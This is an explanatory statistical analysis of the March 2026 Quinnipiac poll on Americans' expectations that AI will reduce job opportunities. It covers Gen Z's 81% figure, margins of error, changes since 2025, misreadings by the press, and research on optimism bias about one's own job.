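# Job-loss fears and Gen Z pessimism about AI in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll

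## How the poll was done and what it asked

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of American adults said AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Gen Z, the youngest generation of adults, gave that answer most often, at 81%.

Quinnipiac, a private university in Connecticut, has run opinion polls since 1988, many of them on elections and national politics. It released these results, including the 81% figure for Gen Z, on March 30, 2026, in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac has used that title for three polls. The 56% figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a third release, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed on September 30 with a headline about threats to human survival.

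### Who answered, and who paid

Between March 19 and March 23, 2026, interviewers spoke by telephone with 1,397 adults, 800 of whom had a job. Quinnipiac uses random digit dialling, in which a computer generates phone numbers at random, so unlisted numbers are as likely to be called as listed ones. Interviewers call both landlines and cell phones, mostly on weekday evenings, and try a number at least three times before giving up, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*. On a landline, the interviewer asks for the adult in the household whose birthday comes next, to avoid over-representing the people who usually answer the phone.

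Quinnipiac now conducts few of its interviews by landline. Its March release doesn't break down interviews by type of phone, but a method sheet for a survey two months later lists 1,184 by cell phone and 132 by landline (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring about the poll's coverage of young adults, few of whom a landline poll would reach.

The people who answer a poll never match the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Each member of an underrepresented group counts for more than one person in the results, and each member of an overrepresented group counts for less. Quinnipiac weights to Census figures for region, gender, age, education and race. In the March poll, 800 of the 1,397 respondents, or 57%, had jobs, and weighting raised that share to 63% in the published table. Employed people were evidently underrepresented in the sample, probably because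 retired people are easier to reach.

Quinnipiac University pays for its polls itself and takes no work from candidates or political organizations, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, advises in its *Journalist Guide to Understanding Polls Surveys* checking whether a poll's sponsor has a stake in the subject. No AI company or campaign group paid for this poll. However, the polling unit is part of the university's marketing office, and two of the university's schools, Computing & Engineering and Business, collaborated on the AI survey. Professors from both schools comment on the results in the release, and their remarks about what the public feels are interpretation rather than results from the tables.

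Quinnipiac's methods also changed slightly between the two polls. The Quinnipiac University Poll's (2025) method sheet for the April 2025 interviews describes questions in English only, while EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) notes that the March 2026 interviews were in English or Spanish. The weighting may have changed too. The April 2025 sheet lists Census characteristics and type of phone service as weights, and the May 2026 sheet adds party identification and the result of the 2024 presidential election, but it is unclear whether Quinnipiac had already added these in March. Either change could move a national figure a little, but together they probably don't explain much of a 14-point rise.

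### The three questions that matter

Interviewers began the AI part of the questionnaire by describing AI as technology that lets computers do tasks people typically do, such as creating text and images or making decisions. They then asked respondents how much they felt they knew about it. Everyone therefore heard AI described as doing human work before answering any questions about it.

Soon afterwards, interviewers asked all adults how concerned they were about AI. People could answer very concerned, somewhat concerned, not so concerned or not concerned at all. The question did not mention jobs, so someone who worried about fake videos or military targeting, but not employment, could also answer "very concerned". Among Gen Z, 78% said they were very or somewhat concerned. That is close to the 81% on jobs, but it measures general concern about AI.

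Quinnipiac also asked all adults whether progress in AI will probably decrease the number of job opportunities for people, increase it, or make little difference. The headline came from this question. Quinnipiac offered the same three answers in April 2025.

The question doesn't specify a time period, so one person may be thinking of next year and another of 2050. It doesn't measure the size of the expected change either, so someone who expects slightly fewer openings for copywriters and someone who expects mass unemployment both answer "decrease". "Job opportunities" might mean vacancies or the total number of jobs. Gallup (2026), another large American pollster, asks about the number of US jobs over the next ten years, which at least specifies the period and the country.

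The job-opportunities question also asks for a prediction, and a person can expect fewer jobs without fearing that outcome, or may even welcome it. Quinnipiac's headline calls Gen Z "the most pessimistic" based on the share who answered "decrease", so "pessimistic" is best read here as expecting fewer jobs.

Interviewers also asked how concerned people were that artificial intelligence may make their own job obsolete, with four answers ranging from very concerned to not concerned at all. They asked this only of people who had just said they were "employed in any capacity", which includes students with weekend jobs as well as full-time workers. The question therefore leaves out anyone looking for a first job, an awkward gap for Gen Z. It also doesn't cover lesser harms, since a worker might expect lower pay or fewer promotions because of AI without expecting the job itself to disappear. Most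 employed respondents, including most of those in Gen Z, said they were not very concerned or not concerned at all.

None of the AI questions asked people to rank their worries, so the poll cannot show whether job losses trouble people more than other concerns, such as false information or surveillance. The closest thing to a ranking came earlier in the interview. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *More Voters Think War With Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026), which has the same interview dates, registered voters chose their biggest personal financial concern from eleven options. Only 4% chose "loss of a job", an option that didn't mention AI, while 21% chose healthcare costs, the most common answer. Quinnipiac published no breakdown of those answers by generation, but they are a useful check on the 70%, because a belief can be very common without being a major worry.

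That earlier release also shows what people were asked before the AI questions. Quinnipiac numbers its questions in the order interviewers ask them. The AI questions began at number 16, after registered voters had answered questions on President Trump, the war with Iran, the economy, gasoline prices and, last, how hard it would be to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill. The job-opportunities question was number 29, right after questions on whether AI does more harm than good, whether business and government are doing enough about it, and whose interests its developers represent. This order might have made some people's answers gloomier, and Quinnipiac reported no experiment with a different order. Any such effect would change the overall level of pessimism more than the gap between generations, since everyone heard the same questions.

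### Margin of error and design effect

A poll of 1,397 people will differ somewhat from a count of every adult in the country because of who happened to be in the sample. The margin of error allows for this. Pollsters conventionally set it at 95% confidence, which means that if they repeated the poll many times in the same way, the range around each result would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. The March poll's margin for all adults is plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, so the range around the 70% result is about 67% to 73%.

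For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin depends on the number of respondents, n, and the share giving an answer, p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The result is largest when p is 50%, and pollsters publish that maximum for the whole survey. With n = 1,397, it is 2.6 points. Quinnipiac's published 3.3 is larger because it includes the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance of an estimate. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect here is (3.3 / 2.6)², or about 1.6. The 1,397 weighted interviews therefore provide about as much information as 880 from a simple random sample.

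To see where the loss comes from, suppose a poll of 100 people includes ten young adults when their share of the population calls for twenty. The pollster counts each of the ten twice and gives each of the other ninety a weight of 0.89, which keeps the total at 100. A fifth of the result now depends on ten people, and one unusual young respondent distorts it twice as much. Under a standard approximation, that single correction raises the variance by 11%. Real polls correct for several characteristics at once, and the increases accumulate. A design effect of 1.6 is ordinary. For example, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an online survey of 1,330 adults from the same season, had one of 1.68.

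The April 2025 poll was about as precise as the March 2026 one, although its published margin of error is smaller. Quinnipiac left the design effect out of the April 2025 margin, so the two published figures are not comparable. The 2.5 points it reported for 1,562 adults is the margin for a simple random sample of that size. For the 1,407 registered voters in the April 2025 sample, the method sheet gives a margin of 2.6 points without the design effect and 3.4 with it. Applying the same ratio to all 1,562 adults gives a margin of about 3.2 points, practically the same as in March 2026.

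### Why a generation's figure is less certain

Quinnipiac University Poll sorts adults by year of birth:

- Gen Z, 1997 to 2008
- Millennials, 1981 to 1996
- Gen X, 1965 to 1980
- Baby Boomers, 1946 to 1964
- the Silent Generation, 1928 to 1945

Gen Z adults were 18 to 29 in March 2026. The 2025 poll's Gen Z group included only people born through 2007, because those born in 2008 were still under 18, so the 2026 group had one more birth year. A single poll can't show whether Gen Z's answers reflect something lasting about people born after 1996 or what people of any generation might say at 22, before starting a career.

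Quinnipiac reports each generation as a subgroup of the sample, and a subgroup has a wider margin of error because it has fewer respondents. AAPOR's *Journalist Cheat Sheet Guide to Polling* (2024) warns that subgroup margins can be much larger than the full survey's. Gen Z's margin depends on the number of Gen Z respondents, but neither the March release nor Quinnipiac's method sheets for April 2025 and May 2026 include a count by generation. Quinnipiac supplies subgroup margins on request.

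Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, which suggests that roughly 280 of the 1,397 respondents were in that age group. The true count is probably lower, because working-age people were underrepresented among those who took the call. The table shows margins of error for a few plausible sample sizes, assuming the design effect within Gen Z is 1.6, as it is in the whole sample.

| Group | Respondents | Margin as a simple random sample | Margin with design effect |
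| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults, March 2026 | 1,397 | 2.6 | 3.3 (published) |
| Employed adults, March 2026 | 800 | 3.5 | 4.3 (published) |
| All adults, April 2025 | 1,562 | 2.5 (published) | about 3.2 |
| Gen Z, if a full fifth of the March sample | 280 | 5.9 | about 7.4 |
| Gen Z, if somewhat under-represented | 200 | 6.9 | about 8.8 |
| Gen Z, if badly under-represented | 150 | 8.0 | about 10.1 |

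Another poll suggests these guesses are roughly right. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,150 adults on the same five days in March. Its margin of error was 4.0 points for the full sample, 6.7 for the 377 Republicans and 8.8 for the 239 people who leaned to neither party.

The margin of error for Gen Z is probably between 7 and 10 points for an answer near 50%. For an answer such as 81%, it is about a fifth smaller, or roughly 6 to 8 points. The margin is larger on the question about people's own jobs, because only employed members of Gen Z answered it. If two-thirds of them had work, that is between 100 and 185 people, with a margin of 9 to 12 points for an answer near 50%. The Quinnipiac University Poll printed no figures on that question for the Silent Generation, presumably because so few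 people over 80 still have a job.

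## What respondents said about AI and jobs, and what changed in a year

In April 2025, 61% of Gen Z and 61% of Millennials expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. By March 2026, those shares had risen to 81% for Gen Z and 71% for Millennials. Older generations also became more pessimistic. The table gives the share of each generation expecting fewer opportunities and the share expecting more, from the Quinnipiac University Poll's 2025 and 2026 tables.

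| Generation | Fewer, April 2025 (%) | Fewer, March 2026 (%) | Change (points) | More, April 2025 (%) | More, March 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z | 61 | 81 | +20 | 15 | 4 |
| Millennials | 61 | 71 | +10 | 10 | 6 |
| Gen X | 56 | 67 | +11 | 14 | 7 |
| Baby Boomers | 56 | 66 | +10 | 11 | 10 |
| Silent Generation | 33 | 57 | +24 | 19 | 13 |
| All adults | 56 | 70 | +14 | 13 | 7 |

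In 2025, 15% of Gen Z respondents expected AI to increase job opportunities, a slightly higher share than in the country as a whole. A year later only 4% did, the lowest share of any generation. In a sample this size, that is probably about nine people. The ratio of Gen Z respondents who expected fewer opportunities to those who expected more rose from 4 to 1 in 2025 to 20 to 1 in 2026.

The share of Gen Z saying AI would make little difference also fell, from 20% to 12%. The 20-point rise in pessimism therefore corresponds to drops of 11 points in optimism, 8 points in "not much of a difference", and 1 point in no opinion. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each year, so these net shifts don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

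The rise among Baby Boomers looks different because their share of optimists barely moved, from 11% to 10%, while the share without an opinion fell from 9% to 4%. About half of their 10-point rise may therefore come from people who had no opinion in 2025 but had one in 2026.

The Silent Generation had the largest rise, at 24 points, but this figure is also the least reliable because national samples include few people over 80. If Quinnipiac reached about 60 of them each year, which is a guess, the true rise could be from 2 to 46 points. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in March 2026, but the poll can't establish that its views changed the most.

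### Party, gender, education, income and type of work

Pessimism rose by at least nine points in every group in the next table, across ages and political affiliations.

| Group | Fewer, April 2025 (%) | Fewer, March 2026 (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 51 | 61 | +10 |
| Democrats | 65 | 78 | +13 |
| Independents | 57 | 73 | +16 |
| Men | 51 | 65 | +14 |
| Women | 61 | 74 | +13 |
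| Four-year college degree | 57 | 73 | +16 |
| No four-year degree | 56 | 68 | +12 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 57 | 72 | +15 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 57 | 76 | +19 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 62 | 71 | +9 |
| Over $200,000 | 48 | 63 | +15 |
| White-collar workers | 58 | 71 | +13 |
| Blue-collar workers | 64 | 73 | +9 |

The widest gap was between parties, with Democrats 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities. The gap between Gen Z and Baby Boomers was 15 points. Young adults lean Democratic, so some of Gen Z's pessimism might reflect party rather than age. Quinnipiac doesn't publish results for each generation by party, so outsiders can't check this directly.

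The published figures limit how much party or gender alone can explain Gen Z's 81%. If every member of Gen Z were a Democrat and answered as Democrats in general do, the result would be 78%. Gender alone can't account for the figure either, since women as a whole were at 74%. A combination of characteristics could explain more (Democratic women may well be above 81%), but Gen Z includes plenty of men and Republicans. Something about being young in 2026 probably adds to the pessimism.

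Type of work made surprisingly little difference, given that a chatbot can attempt an office worker's tasks more easily than a plumber's. Among white-collar workers, 71% expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 73% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were somewhat more likely to say that AI would make little difference (22% against 15%). These categories are loose, because respondents classified their own jobs and a quarter of workers chose "something else".

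People in households earning more than $200,000 were the least pessimistic in both years, but those in households earning $50,000 to $100,000, rather than the poorest, were the most pessimistic in 2026. College graduates were five points more pessimistic than other adults in 2026, after being nearly level with them a year earlier.

### Concern about AI in general

Despite its pessimism about jobs, Gen Z did not appear unusually worried about AI in general. In March 2026, 78% of Gen Z were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 80% of all adults.

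| Generation | Expect fewer job opportunities (%) | Concerned about AI in general (%) | Expect more harm than good in daily life (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z | 81 | 78 | 55 |
| Millennials | 71 | 81 | 52 |
| Gen X | 67 | 79 | 57 |
| Baby Boomers | 66 | 82 | 58 |
| Silent Generation | 57 | 72 | 48 |
| All adults | 70 | 80 | 55 |

Gen Z ranks first on jobs but fourth out of five on general concern, while Baby Boomers rank fourth on jobs and first on general concern. Most of the differences in general concern are small enough to be chance, so the exact order shouldn't carry much weight, but Gen Z is nowhere near the top. Some 35% of Gen Z were very concerned, compared with 38% of all adults. Gen Z was also as excited about AI as adults overall, with 35% of each group very or somewhat excited.

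Interviewers also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% of Gen Z expected more harm and 36% more good. The 55% again matched the national figure, but it was a rise of 13 points since April 2025, compared with 11 points nationally. In April 2025 Gen Z had been the most hopeful generation on this question, with 47% expecting more good and 42% more harm, while the country as a whole leaned towards harm by 44% to 38%.

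The gap between Gen Z and all adults narrowed on education. In April 2025, 64% of Gen Z expected AI to do more harm than good in education, compared with 54% of all adults. In 2026, the figures were 68% and 64%. Many Gen Z adults are students or recently were, so they may have seen AI's effects on coursework earlier than others did. On health care, 48% of Gen Z expected more harm than good, close to the 45% of all adults.

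National opinion on AI's effect on daily life has levelled off since March. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 survey, 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

Gen Z also differed from older adults on a few other questions in March 2026. For instance, 69% of Gen Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, compared with 51% of all adults, and 74% opposed building an AI data center in their community, compared with 65%. These questions were about what people would allow. On the questions about what effects people expected AI to have, Gen Z clearly differed only on the number of jobs.

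If 78% of Gen Z respondents were concerned about AI and 81% expected fewer job opportunities, then between 59% and 78% gave both answers. The two shares add up to 159%, so at least 59% must have been counted twice. These respondents may have been concerned about AI for reasons other than jobs.

### How news reports merged the figures

The two Gen Z figures, 78% and 81%, are close, but they come from different questions. Combs's *Survey shows young Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, gave 78% as the share of Gen Z concerned about AI and its potential to disrupt job opportunities. That number comes from the general-concern question, which didn't mention jobs.

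The swap hides the poll's main finding about young people, who were 11 points above the national figure on the question about jobs. Soon after the 78%, the article gives 80% as the share of all Americans who are concerned, so a reader would reasonably conclude that young adults worry about jobs no more than anyone else. The headline's claim that young Americans are "increasingly" concerned about AI in general can't be checked against Quinnipiac's polls, because Quinnipiac did not ask the general-concern question in April 2025. Among young Americans, the share who expect harm in daily life and the share who expect fewer jobs did both rise.

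TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that 70% of people "are worried about the impact on job opportunities" and that 81% of Gen Z shared this concern. The percentages are correct, but Quinnipiac had asked respondents what they expected to happen, not how worried they were. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reported the prediction accurately but put it under a heading about concern over jobs.

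A majority of respondents expected AI to mean fewer jobs for people in general, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned about their own. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) confused the two when it reported that growing majorities fear AI will take away "their jobs". The same article misreported the rise in the share expecting harm in daily life as an 11% increase. That share rose from 44% to 55%, an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25%.

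The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* carefully separated Gen Z's general concern about AI (78%) from its expectation of job losses (81%), and gave the matching figures for other generations. But its subheading said that Gen Z "fears it most", although the article's own figures show that a slightly higher share of Baby Boomers were concerned.

Quinnipiac's release, like news coverage of the poll, describes the expectation of fewer jobs as fear or worry. It quotes Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, on "too much fear about jobs", and Tamilla Triantoro, a professor in its business school, on Americans being "more worried" about the labor market than about their own jobs. They may be right, since most people who expect fewer jobs presumably dislike the prospect, but Quinnipiac never asked respondents how worried they were about the labor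 market.

### Why the poll can't show that job loss is the leading worry

Quinnipiac didn't ask people to rank their worries about AI. The 70% who expected fewer job opportunities can't be compared with the 80% who were concerned about AI, because expecting fewer jobs is a prediction, not a level of concern.

The questions about whether AI will do more harm than good come closest to comparing topics on the same terms. They covered daily life, education and health care, but not employment. Respondents were most negative about education, where 64% expected more harm than good.

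The April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll gives some reason to doubt that jobs would be people's top concern about AI. In that poll, 86% of adults were concerned that political leaders would use AI to spread fake or misleading information, including 63% who were very concerned. Similarly, 83% were concerned that AI would weaken the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, including 54% who were very concerned. Among Gen Z, 83% were concerned about each. Only 56% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities. That question asked for a prediction rather than a level of concern, but people can only worry about job losses they think are possible, and many of the other 44% said AI would make no difference or would create opportunities.

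A Fox News poll of registered voters, published in April 2026, asked whether AI mostly helps or hurts in several areas. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 63% thought it hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. On US job creation, 56% thought it hurts and 21% thought it helps. On the national economy, the figures were 42% and 27%. Jobs therefore ranked high among the harms people saw, but behind privacy. Even this poll measured where people see harm rather than what worries them most, and registered voters tend to be older than the adult population.

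### Are the differences larger than chance?

To judge a difference between two groups, one needs its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that sampling alone would produce. The calculation starts with the variance of each percentage, with p and n as in the margin-of-error formula and a design effect of 1.6:

variance = 1.6 × p(1 − p) / n

For separate groups, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the variances. By convention, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

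For all adults, both sample sizes are known, so only the design effect in 2025 is an approximation:

- April 2025: 1.6 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 1,562 = 0.000252
- March 2026: 1.6 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,397 = 0.000241
- Standard error of the change: √(0.000252 + 0.000241) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The rise of 14 points is more than six times its standard error. Chance in who was sampled cannot plausibly explain it.

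Results by generation are harder to assess, because Quinnipiac doesn't publish the subgroup counts that AAPOR's *Measuring Sub Group Preferences* (2022) advises journalists to report. The calculations below assume 240 Gen Z and 370 Millennial respondents in 2025, and 220 Gen Z and 330 Millennial respondents in 2026. These counts are a little lower than each generation's share of the population would imply.

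For Gen Z's rise from 61% to 81%:

- April 2025: 1.6 × 0.61 × 0.39 / 240 = 0.00159
- March 2026: 1.6 × 0.81 × 0.19 / 220 = 0.00112
- Standard error of the change: √(0.00159 + 0.00112) = 0.052, or 5.2 points

The 20-point rise is nearly four standard errors, so it too is clearly more than chance. Its size is much less certain, with a 95% range of about 10 to 30 points. The next table shows the same calculation for the other comparisons.

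| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Difference ÷ standard error | 95% range (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults, 2025 to 2026 | 14 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 10 to 18 |
| Gen Z, 2025 to 2026 | 20 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 10 to 30 |
| Millennials, 2025 to 2026 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1 to 19 |
| Gen Z compared with Millennials, 2026 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1 to 19 |
| Gen Z's rise compared with Millennials' rise | 10 | 6.9 | 1.5 | −3 to 23 |

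The 10-point gap between Gen Z and Millennials in 2026 is only just statistically significant. If Quinnipiac reached 150 members of Gen Z rather than 220, the gap would no longer be significant. The published figures of 81% and 71% are also rounded, so the unrounded gap could be barely more than 9 points, which would be right on the threshold. And with five generations there are ten possible pairs to compare, so one borderline result among them isn't strong evidence of a real difference.

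It is much safer to say that Gen Z was more pessimistic than older adults taken together. If Gen Z makes up about a fifth of the weighted sample, the average for everyone older is about 67%. The gap is then 14 points, with a standard error of about 3.8, and would hold under any reasonable change in the assumed counts. Still, this is one poll, and Pew Research Center (2026) found a much smaller age difference in June, with 73% of adults under 30 and 71% of all adults expecting fewer jobs.

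The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. Gen Z and Millennials were level in 2025 and 10 points apart in 2026, so it is tempting to say that Gen Z pulled away during the year. But that claim depends on four separate estimates, each with its own error:

√(0.00159 + 0.00112 + 0.00103 + 0.00100) = 0.069, or 6.9 points

Gen Z's extra 10-point rise is about one and a half standard errors. If opinion in the two generations had changed by the same amount, samples of this size would still show changes that differed by at least 10 points about 15% of the time. Gen Z may already have been gloomier than Millennials in April 2025, and that year's sample may have missed it by chance. Quinnipiac would have needed nearly twice as many respondents from both generations in both years for an extra rise of 10 points to be statistically significant.

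A design effect of 1.6 may be slightly too high within a single generation, because some of the weighting corrects the balance between age groups and has little effect within each group. A smaller value would strengthen the evidence for a gap between Gen Z and Millennials in 2026. But the evidence that Gen Z pulled away falls short of statistical significance even with no design effect.

By the same method, the 9-point gap between men and women is close to three standard errors if each made up about half of the 2026 sample. The 17-point gap between the parties is also well beyond chance, assuming the sample included roughly 300 Republicans and 360 Democrats. The 5-point gap between graduates and other adults and the 2-point gap between blue-collar and white-collar workers could both be due to chance.

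### What else could have moved the figures

A significance test accounts only for chance in who was sampled, so it can't rule out that a difference came from changes in how Quinnipiac conducted the poll or in who belonged to each group.

Gen Z's new members in 2026, people born from roughly April 2007 to March 2008, make up about an eleventh of the group. Even if all of them expected fewer job opportunities, the figure for the rest of Gen Z would still be about 79%, so the newcomers can account for at most 2 of the 20 points. The other members also grew a year older, and some will have left college and started applying for jobs, which makes the comparison less like asking the same people twice in the same circumstances.

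Fewer people lacked an opinion in 2026 than in 2025. In a trend sheet from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which compares questions worded identically in both years, the share with no answer on jobs fell from 7% to 5%. Among those who answered, the share expecting fewer opportunities rose from 60% to 74%. Excluding non-answers hardly changes the overall result and doesn't change the result for Gen Z. The effect is larger on the question about harm in daily life, where the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose by 8 points, compared with 11 points in the headline figures.

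If Quinnipiac began weighting by party between the two polls, the effect was probably small. Replacing five Republicans in every 100 respondents with Democrats would raise the national figure by less than one point.

The effect of question order is harder to assess. Before the jobs question in March 2026, interviewers asked respondents how excited and how concerned they were about AI, and whether it was developing faster than they expected. None of those questions was in the April 2025 poll. People who have just said they are concerned may be more likely to predict something bad. But the 2025 respondents had just answered four questions about AI screening job applications, loan applications and insurance claims and helping the police to identify suspects, which could also have made some of them more pessimistic. It is impossible to know which set of questions had more effect, but it seems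 plausible that question order shifted the result by a point or two, not by 14.

General gloom about the economy could also explain the change, since the March 2026 interviews took place during the war with Iran, but people had reason to be gloomy in April 2025 too. Those interviews began on April 3, just after President Trump had imposed sweeping tariffs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Voters More Than 3 to 1 See Trump’s Tariffs Hurting U.S. Economy* (2025), which comes from the same round of calls, 72% of voters expected the tariffs to hurt the economy in the short term.

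## Why more people fear for the job market than for their own job

The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked American workers three times how concerned they are that AI may make their own job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Even after that rise, most workers were not worried about their own job, while 70% of all adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

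The table gives the share of employed adults who were concerned about their own job, from the Quinnipiac University Poll's 2025 and 2026 tables.

| Employed adults | April 2025 (%) | March 2026 (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z | 19 | 26 | +7 |
| Millennials | 24 | 34 | +10 |
| Gen X | 23 | 25 | +2 |
| Baby Boomers | 18 | 35 | +17 |
| Men | 16 | 23 | +7 |
| Women | 27 | 39 | +12 |
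| White-collar workers | 25 | 32 | +7 |
| Blue-collar workers | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| All employed adults | 21 | 30 | +9 |

The overall rise of 9 points is clearly more than chance. Quinnipiac surveyed 867 employed adults in 2025 and 800 in 2026. With a design effect of 1.6, the standard error of the change is 2.7 points, less than a third of the rise.

Gen Z was the generation most likely to expect fewer job opportunities, yet it was among the less worried about its own jobs. But these subgroups are small. If Quinnipiac reached about 140 employed members of Gen Z, the 95% range around the 26% who were worried runs from about 17% to 35%, which includes every other generation's result. The poll therefore can't show that young workers feel safer than older ones, but it gives no sign that they feel less safe, which is surprising given their pessimism about the job market. The jump among Baby Boomers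 is probably partly noise too, since few people that age still work.

Triantoro, the Quinnipiac business professor, called the pattern a "Workforce Paradox" in 2025 and said in 2026 that people seemed "more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves" losing out. That describes the answers fairly, but they don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone who expects AI to eliminate 3% of jobs should answer "decrease" to the question about the job market and can reasonably be unconcerned about their own job. The 40-point gap between 70% and 30% therefore doesn't measure how badly people misjudge their own risk.

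### Separate judgments with different roots

A gap also appears in surveys with more closely matched questions, and it predates chatbots. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) analyzed a survey from February and March 2019 of 5,147 people in the United States and Germany, aged 18 to 55, who had a job or were looking for one. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected them to lower it. Just over a quarter were concerned about becoming unemployed themselves within five years.

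Arntz and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how gloomy people were about the country and how afraid they were for themselves, which suggests that people don't work out their own risk from the national picture. The characteristics of people's jobs were good predictors of whether they feared for themselves, but did not predict what they thought would happen to unemployment in general.

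Expectations for the job market can be only loosely connected to concern about one's own job. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities, but among those with jobs, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were concerned about their own. A year earlier, those figures were 31% and 16%, so the pattern may not last.

*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in several countries, found that people in India and Denmark who used AI at work were more likely than others to think it would replace them, but less likely to see it as a threat to society.

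However, personal experience affects how people see the economy. *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by the economists Kuchler and Zafar, which found that people who lost their jobs became more pessimistic about national unemployment. A 22-year-old whose job applications go unanswered might generalize in the same way, and would then count toward Gen Z's 81% but not appear in the own-job results.

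### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that bad outcomes are more likely for other people than for oneself. The psychologist Neil Weinstein documented it in 1980, when people rated their own chances of many misfortunes as below average, which can't be true of most people. Telling them the real odds did not eliminate the bias. Triantoro's remark that people don't picture themselves on the losing end suggests something similar.

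Ford (2026) argues in *Substance or Spectacle?* that a gap between the two worries is not enough to prove this bias. Suppose AI will eliminate two out of ten jobs, and all ten workers know which two. All ten will expect fewer jobs, but only two will fear for their own, and none of them will be wrong. To show bias, a researcher would have to know each person's true risk, which nobody knows yet.

Ford, of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, looked for indirect evidence in a December 2022 Pew survey. Among about 5,100 workers, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, and 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford reasoned that if the gap came from a fixed habit of mind, it should be the same however much people used AI, but it differed. Those who expected a major impact on workers in general were more likely than the rest to expect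 one on themselves, by 40 percentage points among light users and 50 points among heavy users.

This is weak evidence against a fixed bias. Heavy users may differ from light users in ways that Ford could not adjust for. ChatGPT was also less than three weeks old at the time, so most of the heavy use must have involved other kinds of AI. A "major impact" can also be a good one, although Ford treats that answer as a sign of concern.

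Another approach is to ask workers how likely they are to lose their job and compare their answers with what happens. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, using a survey of 25,146 Americans over six rounds. In March 2026, the month of the Quinnipiac poll, they asked all workers for the first time, not only those who used AI at work. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

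That number is high. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13% on average. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. So far, workers seem to have overestimated their own risk, whereas optimism bias would have led them to underestimate it. But respondents were asked about a two-year period that ends in 2028, so they may still be right.

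The average of 20% is compatible with a poll in which most workers were unconcerned, because a minority with high estimates pulled it up. Among workers who did not use AI in their jobs, 53% put their chance of losing the job to AI below 5%, as did 40% of those who did use it. Quinnipiac's results look similarly uneven, with 48% of workers not concerned at all and 10% very concerned.

### What happens when researchers warn people

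If people resist applying bad news to themselves, a warning about automation should make them more worried about the country but no more worried about their own job. Several experiments have tested similar predictions.

The clearest example comes from *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022). In August and September 2022, 2,977 American adults read a short newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its staff. Some read a version that gave no reason for the layoffs, while the others read that machines would take over part of the work. Those who read about machines were more pessimistic about what technology would do to American workers in general, but not about what it would do to their own job or career. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, so any effect on people's view of their own job was probably small.

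A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. For comparison, people's concern about their own jobs rose by the equivalent of nearly 0.3 standard deviations between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls, if worry follows a bell curve.

Ladreit's result fits optimism bias, but it could also be a reasonable response to the information people were given. A dental receptionist who reads an article about a food factory has good reason to reconsider their view of factory jobs, but the article contains no information about their own job.

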